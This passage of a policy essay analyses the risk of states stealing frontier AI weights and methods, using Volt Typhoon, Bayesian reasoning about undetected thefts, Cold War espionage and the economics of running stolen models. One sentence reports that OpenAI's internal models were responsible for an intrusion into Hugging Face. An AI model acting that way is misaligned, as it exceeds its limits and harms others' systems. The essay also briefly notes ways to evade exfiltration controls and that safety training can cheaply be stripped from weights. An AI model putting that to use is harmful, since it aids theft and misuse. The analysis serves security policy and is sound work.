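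Buchanan and Cunningham worry that during a crisis a government could mistake spying for preparation for an attack and strike first. Studies of real incidents, surveys and simulations have found little connection between cyber attacks and escalation. Buchanan and Cunningham answer that these studies may not apply to a military crisis between the United States and China, because the two countries had none in the period when both could hack each other. That is a fair point, but it leaves the size of the risk unknown.

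### The dispute over Volt Typhoon

American officials became more certain about the purpose of Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group inside American infrastructure, between 2023 and 2024. In May 2023 Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis, according to Bamber and Shelley. The governments' first release was also cautious, but a day later the NSA's cybersecurity director, Rob Joyce, publicly agreed with Microsoft, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI expressed high confidence that the group was preparing for disruption and called its behavior "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". The intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, treated the purpose as settled.

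The agencies' claims about the hackers became firmer, as officials' claims about Iraq's aluminum tubes had, but the agencies had new evidence from investigating break-ins. The hackers took little data, kept their stolen passwords current and tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment. At some sites they could have reached the security cameras. The choice of victims is the most important evidence, because a town's water department has few secrets that a foreign government would want. Canada's cybersecurity agency thought the direct threat to Canada was probably lower, which is consistent with the hackers preparing for a conflict with the United States.

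However, the argument from low-value targets covers only some of the victims. Kapko reports that victims found since then include defense contractors, government bodies, universities and telecom companies, which spies would normally want to enter. The group has also copied military documents, so it is evidently doing some spying. A spy might even have a use for a small utility, since some of the small victims serve larger organizations. But that would not explain the default passwords on control equipment. Most likely, the group both spies and prepares for disruption.

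Ferazza and Mersinas, in *New Naval Strategy, Not Cyberwar*, put more weight on the spying. They describe Chinese hacking of ports and shipping as "espionage-forward" and argue that China saves its hard-won access because it is too valuable to use up on a show of force. They agree that Volt Typhoon was prepositioning, but this adds little to the official case because their strongest evidence is the wording of the American advisory.

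Peterson, in *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure*, treats access to critical infrastructure as something every major power seeks and tolerates. Nitro Zeus, the American plan to disrupt Iran's air defenses, supports this. If Peterson is right, the official account of Volt Typhoon's purpose becomes more believable, but that purpose is a weaker sign that China has decided to attack. An article in China-US Focus objects that the American evidence is not enough to show that a state was behind the hacking. This objection concerns attribution rather than purpose.

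Chinese officials may have partly answered both questions. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting in December 2024. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as an admission. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. China would also gain from seeming ready to attack if that discouraged the United States from defending Taiwan, much as Khrushchev gained from boasting about missiles.

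Even if the official case is right, wanting the option to cause a blackout is different from having decided to cause one. Ferren, Segal and Doshi write in *The Cyber Gap* that China wants leverage in peacetime and the ability to wreak havoc in a war, which is now a common view. Mike Waltz, shortly before becoming national security adviser, said that the hackers were putting "cyber time bombs" on American infrastructure, but a time bomb goes off unless somebody stops it, and China would have to choose to act. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, think it is unlikely to do so without a crisis or war. They expect that little could stop China from trying to disrupt military targets in a war over Taiwan, but that it might spare civilian ones for fear of uniting Americans behind the war. They also note that in 2018 the United States accused Russia of getting into American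 energy, nuclear and water systems. As of early 2025, Russia had apparently never used that access for an attack, even after it invaded Ukraine.

### What would show that a state intends to steal AI

Claims about AI theft have the same gap between access and purpose. An AI company with weak defenses gives thieves an opportunity, and China's record shows that its hackers are capable. Neither fact shows that anyone in the Chinese government has ordered the theft of a model.

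According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, China steals intellectual property to become technologically self-sufficient. That motive and China's many past thefts make an attempt on AI companies fairly likely, so assuming that China will try is a smaller mistake than assuming the same of most other countries. In the invented example of the four-step chain, the careful analyst put the probability of an attempt at 0.6. Raising it to 1 increases the expected harm by two-thirds, from $6.5 billion to $10.8 billion. For a capable state with only a 2 percent chance of trying, the same assumption would make the estimate 50 times too high.

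A state's general motive doesn't establish what it wants from a particular company, or when. Better evidence of its intent would come from what hackers do or from the people who direct them.

| Finding | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company has weak defenses | Opportunity | Whether anyone plans to use it |
| A state's hackers have entered well-defended networks elsewhere | Capability | Whether they want AI models |
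| Hackers enter the AI company's network | Intent to get in | What they came for |
| They search for the weights and start copying them | Intent to take the weights | Who wanted them |
| A ministry's order or contract names the model | Intent by part of the state | How high the approval went |

Buchanan's problem returns in the third row. Hackers inside an AI company's network might want its customers' conversations, its employees' emails or its plans for defending itself. They could also keep their access and wait for a better model. Copying the weights is much less ambiguous, since few purposes other than theft require it, but by then the theft is under way. Attempts to recruit employees with access to the weights could reveal the aim earlier.

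Even clear evidence that someone wanted the weights may not show that a state did. Chinese AI companies have an obvious commercial interest in American models, and the accusations of distillation, if true, show that some act on it. A company working alone usually lacks a ministry's spies, its stock of undisclosed software flaws and its protection from the police. Suppose a company scores 0.2 for capability and 0.9 for intent, and a ministry scores 0.9 and 0.2. If threat is capability multiplied by intent, each scores 0.18. An analyst who speaks only of "China" may combine the ministry's capability with the company's intent and get 0.81, four and a half times as much, even though there may be no adversary with both.

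That combination would be correct if the ministry were stealing on the company's behalf, so evidence of a link between them is important. In the Salt Typhoon case, for example, the NSA named two Chinese companies as government contractors (The Washington Times, 2026). Who the hackers are can also suggest their purpose. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that China's civilian intelligence service and its contractors typically collect intelligence, while military teams prepare attacks on infrastructure. This division is only a rough guide, since an army unit was behind APT1's thefts from companies.

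China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and people often cite it as proof that Chinese companies act for the government. The law shows that the government can demand a company's help, but not that it has done so in a given case, and it is little evidence of whether a ministry would steal something because a company asked.

Contractors make it harder to infer what a government intended. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, sometimes broke into networks at the request of government agencies and sometimes on its own initiative, then tried to sell the agencies what it had taken. No official ordered the thefts i-Soon initiated, though the prospect of a government buyer encouraged them. Jervis warned that people tend to see another government's behavior as more centralized and planned than it is.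 If a contractor like i-Soon stole a model's weights and offered them to a ministry, investigators who later found them on a government computer could easily conclude that the ministry had planned the theft.

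## What the absence of detected intrusions shows

Investigators who found a stolen model on a foreign government's computer would know that a theft had happened, even if they didn't know who had ordered it. But as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no "confirmed, publicly documented" theft of model weights. That wording doesn't rule out thefts that nobody noticed, that a company suspects but can't prove, or that somebody has kept secret.

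*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, lists several other security failures at AI companies. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. None of these was a known theft of weights.

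The absence of detected intrusions may mean that the defenses have held or that no capable thief has tried. A skilled theft might also have gone undetected, but the lack of reports is not a sign that one took place.

### How far silence should lower the estimate

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the amount by which an observation should change an estimate. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it didn't. For example, a 20 percent chance of theft corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Here the observation is silence, meaning that no theft has become public:

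odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if there was a theft) ÷ P(silence if there was no theft)

If no theft has occurred, the probability of seeing no report is close to 1, because only a false alarm could produce one. The absence of a report therefore multiplies the odds of a theft by about the probability that a real theft would go undetected or undisclosed. If that probability is 0.7, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.175, and the chance of a theft falls from 20 percent to 15 percent. If it is 0.1, the odds fall to 0.025 and the chance to about 2 percent.

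The absence of detected AI thefts is harder to interpret than the years without a cyber Pearl Harbor. Nobody could overlook a national blackout, but a theft can go unnoticed because the victim still has the files.

Without false alarms, silence can't raise the odds of a theft, because it is certain when nothing has been stolen and can't be any more likely after a theft. With false alarms, silence would raise the odds only if a report were less likely after a real theft than when nothing had been stolen. The pessimist would presumably become more confident of a theft if a company announced one. If hearing nothing also made them more confident, they would end up more confident whatever happened, so they should have started with a higher estimate.

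However, the absence of detected intrusions does change which kind of thief is more likely to have succeeded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 20 percent is split equally between a skilled thief, who would go undetected 90 percent of the time, and a careless one, who would go undetected 20 percent of the time.

| | Before | Chance of silence | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 80% | 100% | 88% |
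| Theft by a skilled thief | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Theft by a careless thief | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The total chance of a theft falls from 20 percent to 12 percent. The chance that a skilled thief succeeded barely changes. Skilled thieves' share of the total rises from half to about four-fifths only because the absence of detected intrusions nearly rules out theft by careless ones.

### Team B and the missing Soviet system

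The United States relied on its missile submarines surviving a Soviet nuclear attack, because the Soviet navy couldn't find them. In their joint estimate for 1975, the American intelligence agencies saw little chance that the Soviet Union would learn to find and track the submarines in the open ocean within ten years. In 1976 a panel of American experts treated the failure to find a Soviet system for doing this as a hint that one existed.

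A presidential advisory board believed that the intelligence agencies were generally underestimating Soviet weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes how George Bush, then the director of central intelligence, agreed to let three outside panels study the agencies' data to see whether it supported different conclusions. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on Soviet objectives.

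Soviet sonar, which finds submarines by sound, was behind American sonar. Team B argued that the Soviet Union had therefore spent heavily since the mid-1960s on other ways to find submarines, such as detecting their magnetism or wakes. In its now-declassified report, the panel wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have put some of these systems into service.

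The spending was a good reason to start with a higher estimate. Finding no system was then a reason to lower it, at least a little, since American intelligence might have noticed one if it existed. The panel gave little attention to the simpler explanation that the research hadn't worked.

Team B also made a narrower claim that holds up better. It said that the chance of Soviet success was "not zero" and that American analysts understood too little of the research to make a firm ten-year forecast. In terms of Bayes' rule, this is an argument that a real system could easily have escaped notice, so the lack of evidence should count for less. The agencies' record supports this argument, since they had underestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1960s. But a poor record of detection can only bring the multiplier closer to 1, the value at which a lack of evidence leaves the estimate unchanged.

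Later evidence supported the agencies' forecast more than Team B's suggestion, though the panel was right that the Soviet Union took these methods seriously. According to GeoGarage (2017), a blog about marine mapping, the Soviet navy did fit attack submarines with a device for detecting wakes. But Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) says that the CIA was not very impressed with Soviet sonar and magnetic detectors, and thought the Soviet navy's best option was to find a submarine and follow it. Following one submarine is very different from locating a whole fleet in the open ocean. *US Military's Nightmare*, from the American defense think tank CSBA, says that quiet American submarines have been considered largely immune to such threats since the Cold War. The physics of most alternative methods had been known for decades, but computers were not powerful enough to exploit it.

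People still disagree about Team B's work as a whole. *From the Archives* (2025), published by NIPP, another defense think tank, praises the panel for exposing bad habits such as "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The Senate committee found some of the panel's technical criticism valid but objected that its conclusions were predetermined because its members represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not judge whose estimates were correct.

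### How likely a theft would be to become public

The public hears of a theft only if someone discovers it and someone discloses it. The best recent figures on discovery come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers intrusions the company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program designed to give hackers lasting access, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

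In 52 percent of all cases, the victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion. Outsiders alerted the victim in 34 percent, and the attackers did in 14 percent, often to demand a ransom. A spy has no reason to alert the victim, and if the cases where attackers did so are excluded, outsiders alerted about 40 percent of the victims, who might otherwise have remained unaware for much longer.

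Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose spies break into 100 companies, 60 of the companies eventually find out, and half of those do so within 122 days. The published median dwell time would be 122 days, but only 30 of the 100 companies would have discovered the intrusion by then. The median would be the same if the other 40 had never been hacked. Dwell times therefore can't show what share of intrusions stay hidden, though long dwell times make it more plausible that many do. Several of the state operations in the previous sections also stayed out of public view for years.

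Even a company that finds the intruders may not learn what they took. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its findings, that many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days. If one of them discovers an intrusion 393 days after it began, the logs from the first ten months are gone. Some hackers also erase logs. Mandiant sells investigations and monitoring, so it benefits if companies worry about this, but the arithmetic is right. An AI company in that position could not confirm a theft of its weights even if one had happened.

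Outsiders may be less likely to notice the theft of model weights than the theft of other data. Police and security companies often notice a theft when criminals offer the data for sale or reuse the same servers against other victims. A state that runs a stolen model in its own data center doesn't have to do either. An intelligence agency spying on that state might still find the model, but it might keep quiet to protect its source. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies lack access to governments' classified information about threats.

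The victim also has reasons to keep quiet. News of a theft could drive away customers, scare investors and bring lawsuits or new regulation. Data breach laws mostly protect personal information, which does not include model weights. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose hacks that matter to investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2025. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 break-in to its messaging system but not the public, which learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later.

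Some victims disclose intrusions quickly. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. An AI company might also disclose a theft to get help from the government, and employees can leak what their managers hide. AI companies have been willing to accuse Chinese competitors of distillation, but that accusation is easier to make because it doesn't involve admitting to a break-in.

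Nobody has measured either probability for model weights, but the table shows what various guesses would imply, starting from a 20 percent chance of theft. The multiplier is 1 minus the product of the first two columns.

| Chance that someone discovers the theft | Chance that the public then hears of it | Multiplier for the odds | Chance of a theft after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.91 | 19% |
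| 50% | 60% | 0.70 | 15% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.36 | 8% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 2% |

A multiplier of 0.1 requires discovery and disclosure to each be about 95 percent likely. That is hard to believe for theft by a skilled state, because spies often go unnoticed for a long time and victims have many reasons to say nothing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts AI companies' defenses at about the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not states. A company that can't keep a state out may also fail to notice the intrusion. A multiplier of 0.7 is a reasonable guess for state theft, but anything from about 0.4 to 0.9 is defensible.

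The multiplier also depends on how long ago the theft happened. Investigators have had years to discover a theft from 2023, but they probably wouldn't have found one from last month yet. The absence of detected thefts is therefore weakest as evidence about the newest models, which are usually the ones most worth stealing.

### Weights compared with secrets

A company is more likely to notice the theft of model weights than the theft of most other things. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a model's weights as amounting to a single computer file, which a company can keep in a limited number of places and watch closely. The file is also large, at about 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each.

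The size of a model's weights won't by itself expose a thief who copies them slowly. The Chinese group that took 6.5 terabytes from one organization in ten months could have copied a 2-terabyte file of weights in about three months at the same pace, which is less than the median dwell time for espionage. But a company can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying the file would take about five and a half years, and a faster thief would have to break the limit and might set off an alarm. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had controls of this kind. A thief could still compress the file, disable the limit or persuade an employee to carry the weights out on a hard drive.

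Stolen weights are also easy to recognize if they turn up, because anyone with the originals can compare the two. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers, and the leak soon became publicly known. But a thief who wants to keep an advantage over competitors has good reason not to post the weights.

Algorithmic secrets are much harder to track, because an engineer who reveals one in conversation creates no log entry. If a competitor later uses the same method, its researchers may have discovered it themselves. Assuming that 98 percent of such leaks stay hidden, detecting none would reduce the estimated probability of a leak only from 20 percent to 19.7 percent. Anyone who says that no theft from an AI company has come to light should therefore specify the kind of theft, because the lack of known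 cases is almost no evidence against the theft of methods, even where it is modest evidence against the theft of weights.

### Making silence more informative

The absence of reported thefts would be better evidence that none had occurred if thefts were more likely to be noticed and reported. A company can test whether it would notice a theft by having its own team or hired hackers try to copy a dummy file as large as the real model weights, without warning the people who monitor the network. Mandiant recommends tests in which hired hackers imitate current attackers and the company measures how long its defenders take to notice.

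A few successful tests don't prove much. If defenders catch all ten simulated thefts, they could still be missing up to about 26 percent of such attempts, at the 95 percent confidence level. If they catch thirty out of thirty, the upper limit is about 10 percent. These figures apply only to thieves about as skilled as the testers, and a state's hackers may be better. A company could also publish only its successful tests, so outsiders would need to know how many it ran.

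Independent auditors could address that problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is about rigorous outside assessment of the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. An audit would have to do more than review written policies. If auditors examined a year of outgoing traffic and found nothing unusual, that would be evidence about thefts in that year, as long as the logs were complete and an intruder couldn't have altered them. Auditors could also confirm how many simulated thefts the defenders missed.

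A duty to report would address the second part. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. Bengio and colleagues write that signatories commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. The public would learn more if the office regularly published how many thefts of weights companies had reported, even when the number was zero. Companies still couldn't report thefts they hadn't noticed.

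Companies could also publish a signed statement every year that they know of no theft of their weights, with legal penalties for lying. The penalties would give readers some reason to believe each statement. If a company that had always signed stopped without explanation, readers would have reason to think a theft more likely, because a company that knew of no theft would probably have signed.

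## What thieves can do with stolen technology and stolen model weights

A thief who escapes notice must still use what they stole. This is the third of the chain's four steps, and its probability depends heavily on the technology and the thief.

A thief's ability to use stolen technology depends largely on what management scholars call absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defines it as a company's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability comes mostly from prior related knowledge. In one experiment they describe, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Companies that do their own research are also better at using research done by others.

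They argue that hiring a few experts is not enough, because the experts have to pass on what they learn to colleagues who know enough to follow. They also warn that a company that neglects a field early may lose the chance to become good at it later. If they are right, spying works better as a supplement to research than as a replacement for it.

### Jet engines and the atomic bomb

*From Exploitation to Innovation* (Lindsay and Cheung, 2015) applies this idea to Chinese hacking by separating acquisition, absorption and application. A hacker who copies the design of a turbine has acquired it, and counts of stolen files measure only this step. Engineers absorb the design when they understand it well enough to make the part, and a factory applies it by building engines reliable enough for an air force to use.

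China has acquired American weapon designs. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in the United States to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that such thefts had not given China equally good weapons because weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Many scholars had assumed that countries behind the leader have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can copy what the leader spent decades working out. Gilli and Gilli think imitation was easier a century ago, when Germany soon matched HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made older ones obsolete.

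Jet engines are Gilli and Gilli's best example. The turbine blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal with cooling channels inside. A drawing shows the shape of the blade, but engineers learn how to run the furnace through years of failed castings. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they also write that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. China began developing its WS-10 engine in the 1980s and was still buying Russian engines for many of its fighters in the 2010s.

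Their argument is weaker for software. In War on the Rocks, they point out that even 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code would cause serious trouble for a fighter's designers, since the software runs to millions of lines. Developers writing new code have to fix those defects themselves, but a thief who copies the finished code gets the corrections too.

Matching the best American fighter is also a demanding test, because a somewhat worse copy can still be dangerous. By 2021 China was flying its own stealth fighter with Chinese engines. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to a congressional commission, attributed improvements in Chinese weapons to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen. So the difficulty of absorbing designs delayed China's progress but did not stop it.

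The Soviet atomic bomb shows how much theft can help a well-prepared thief. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb program, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spying, so the theft probably saved two or three years.

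Soviet physicists could use Fuchs's description because they had studied nuclear chain reactions since before the war, and they checked the stolen information as they worked. The government also put hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners, to work on mines, reactors and factories. Fuchs could not supply uranium or plutonium, and the shortage of both was a major reason the test did not happen sooner.

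### What East Germany gained from spying

Individual cases can support almost any view of how much theft helps the thief. The best systematic evidence comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies and universities. The Stasi's database of the informants' reports from 1970 to 1989 survived by luck, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses all 189,725 items in it.

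The two economists used the Stasi's keywords to assign the items to 16 industries. For each industry in both Germanys, they estimated total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labor and equipment. They then tested whether the productivity gap between West and East shrank faster in industries where the Stasi had recently received more information relative to the industry's size. They controlled for patenting, the initial gap, lasting differences between industries, and events that affected every industry in a given year.

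The productivity gap between West and East Germany did shrink faster. An extra 1.4 items of information per million euros of output, which is one standard deviation, lowered the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7 percent over three years. The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, so the economists repeated the test with only those informants who were already active in 1970, and the effect became somewhat larger. They also found no systematic link between the Stasi's reports and West Germany's productivity gaps with 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the information.

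The spying had a modest effect on the whole East German economy. East German productivity was about 35 percent of West German productivity in 1989, and by the 2017 estimate it would have been about 33 percent without the spying. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that the ratio would have been 13.3 percent lower, which works out to about 30 percent.

The Stasi focused most on electronics and computing. West German productivity in that sector was 376 percent higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. Without the spying, the 1989 gap would have been 562 percent. East Germany still fell further behind in this fast-moving industry during two decades of theft, but by much less than it would have otherwise.

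The results also support Cohen and Levinthal. The effect was about twelve times as large where East Germany was closest to West German technology as where it was furthest behind, and in the group furthest behind it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the benefit came from a few excellent items. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of the items they assessed "very valuable".

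Spying also seems to have displaced research. The same increase of 1.4 items per million euros went with a drop in later East German patent applications of about half their average level. Research may have fallen by less than patenting did, because a company can't honestly patent an invention that someone else has already made. A government might also be content to spend less on research. Glitz and Meyersson put the benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks, while the foreign intelligence service's yearly operating budget was in the tens of millions, so the spying would have paid off even if its true cost was many times higher.

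East Germany was an unusual thief. Western embargoes cut it off from legal ways of getting technology, and its engineers shared a language and, until 1945, an industrial tradition with the people they were copying. A country with more legal access to technology might gain less from spying, and one with less in common with its target might find stolen documents harder to use.

### Running a stolen model

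Model weights are closer to a finished product than to a blueprint. To run them, a thief needs suitable chips, a description of the model's structure and the right software, but very little of the skill that went into training. Many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download, even though they could not have trained them. After Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, hobbyists had its smallest version running on laptops within two weeks.

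Large models are too big to run on a laptop. American companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At one byte per parameter, a stolen model of that size would take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips would hold the weights. With some room for the text the model is working on, a thief would need about 24 chips, or three ordinary servers.

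Serving many people takes far more chips. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table assumes that each chip produces 500 tokens a second, that peak demand is three times the average, and that a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. It also assumes that a person chatting with the model uses 20,000 tokens a day, including the model's hidden reasoning, and that a person using it as an agent uses 2 million. All of the table's inputs are rough assumptions except the model's size and the chip's memory.

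| Use of the stolen model | Chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 24 | about $1 million |
| A million people chatting | about 1,400 | about $56 million |
| A million people with agents | about 140,000 | about $5.6 billion |

Any of these figures could be several times too high or too low, but the first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly 6,000. Even a single copy running all day at the assumed speed would produce about a billion tokens, enough to supply 500 of those agents.

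A criminal group could afford the first row, and a large company the second. The third would strain even a big country's supply of chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent. While chips are running a stolen model, they can't train a new one or run the thief's own models, so the benefit of the theft is only the difference in quality between the stolen model and the thief's own.

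Weights do not contain instructions for training the next model, or a record of which data the company used, which experiments failed or how engineers kept a long training run from breaking down. But a thief can learn details of the model's design from them, and can use the model to write research code or to produce unlimited answers for training another model. A stolen model that was very good at AI research could therefore be worth much more to the thief than the value of its answers to ordinary users.

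### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

The benefit of stolen weights depends on how good a model the thief could have had without them. Epoch AI measures this with an index that combines many tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have made their own comparisons. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a more recent outlook.

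| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Chinese models and competitors, outlook in November 2026 | up to 9 months | Ahmed |

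The gap also varies by skill. Some analysts thought Kimi K3 had nearly caught up with the best American models, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than those models at hacking.

Converting test scores into months adds more uncertainty. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 at 158. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the five-point gap is about four months. But when Epoch AI compared open and closed models, it equated eight points with four months, which would make the gap two and a half months.

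Suppose that American models and the thief's own models improve at the same steady pace, with the thief G months behind. A model stolen on its release date is at first G months better than anything the thief has. The advantage shrinks as the thief's own models improve, and after G months it is gone. On a graph this makes a triangle, so the total benefit is proportional to G × G ÷ 2. If the thief starts using the model d months after its release, the formula becomes:

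total benefit = (G − d)² ÷ 2

If the theft happens before release, d is negative. The table sets the benefit at 1 for a thief who is seven months behind and gets the model on its release date.

| Thief's usual gap | In use 3 months before release | In use at release | In use 3 months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 14 months | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

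Because the thief's benefit scales with the square of the time saved, even small delays reduce it a lot. A three-month delay, about as long as copying the weights slowly and carefully might take, removes two-thirds of the benefit for a thief seven months behind. Unreleased models are worth the most, so a company has good reason to protect a model most strictly before release.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with China's gap of four to nine months. It also seems too high for a country with no AI industry, which can already download open-weight models that are only about four months behind. "Years" could be right if companies stopped releasing open-weight models, or if the stolen model greatly sped up the thief's research.

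The calculation also assumes a single theft. A thief with lasting access to a company's network could take each new model and never fall behind, much as Volt Typhoon kept returning for new copies of a password database. Progress also comes in jumps. If one model is much better at finding software flaws, a few months with it may be more useful to a thief than a year with its predecessor.

Kao and Tadepalli provide some indirect evidence that stolen technology becomes outdated. The companies in their data lost the most revenue in industries that spend relatively little on research, where the important technology is already established. The AI industry spends heavily on research and its technology is still developing, so a victim could often replace what it lost with something better. But few of the thefts in their sample involved anything like model weights.

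### Stolen methods and copied answers

To use a stolen training method, a thief needs people who understand it and enough chips to test it. Leading Chinese companies have such people. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the company has released large language models since March 2021, according to CAISI (2026). In November 2025, CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies could build models as good as the best in China.

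Stealing AI methods is therefore more like the Soviet bomb case than the jet engine case. The thief's researchers already work on the same problems and can test an idea on a small model in days, whereas copying a jet engine requires learning to cast turbine blades first. The East German results support this comparison, since spying helped most in industries that were nearly level with the West. But a company that is nearly level may soon discover the method itself, so a secret is probably most valuable to a company that can use it but would have needed a long time to find it.

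Efficient methods are especially useful to a thief with few chips. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months, a method that cuts that requirement by 20 percent equals about two and a half months of progress. But the shortage of chips also slows the thief, because nobody can tell whether a method works at full scale without training a large model.

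Distillation also requires the ability to train models. Just Security notes that the gains probably vary with the lab's ability to fit the answers into its own training, which is its absorptive capacity. According to SCSP, Anthropic has attributed about 45 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), they would total 90 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 160 times as many. Copied answers can improve a model that is already good, but a company without such a model would have to build or download one first.

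The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the model that revived talk of China catching up. Moonshot may have chosen better questions, also copied other companies' models, or had better engineers. SCSP acknowledges that test scores can't separate the effect of distillation from China's own progress.

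### Harms from one copy and harms from thousands

Some of the harm people fear from stolen weights requires only one copy. A criminal could use it to break into companies, and a terrorist group could ask it for help with a weapon. The model's safeguards would not stop them for long. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists experiments in which researchers with access to a model's weights cheaply removed its safety training. In one, they removed it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing power. A newer and larger model would cost more to alter, but anyone with the 24 chips needed to run it could probably afford to do so. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves, unlike AI companies, have no reputation or customers to lose by using a model dangerously.

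For this kind of harm, the chance that the thief can use the weights is close to 1, so the added harm depends on how much more dangerous the stolen model is than one anybody can download. UK AISI describes the four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar. Theft by criminals could eliminate most of that time. Theft by a state might not if the state kept the model to itself, although somebody could steal it again or sell it.

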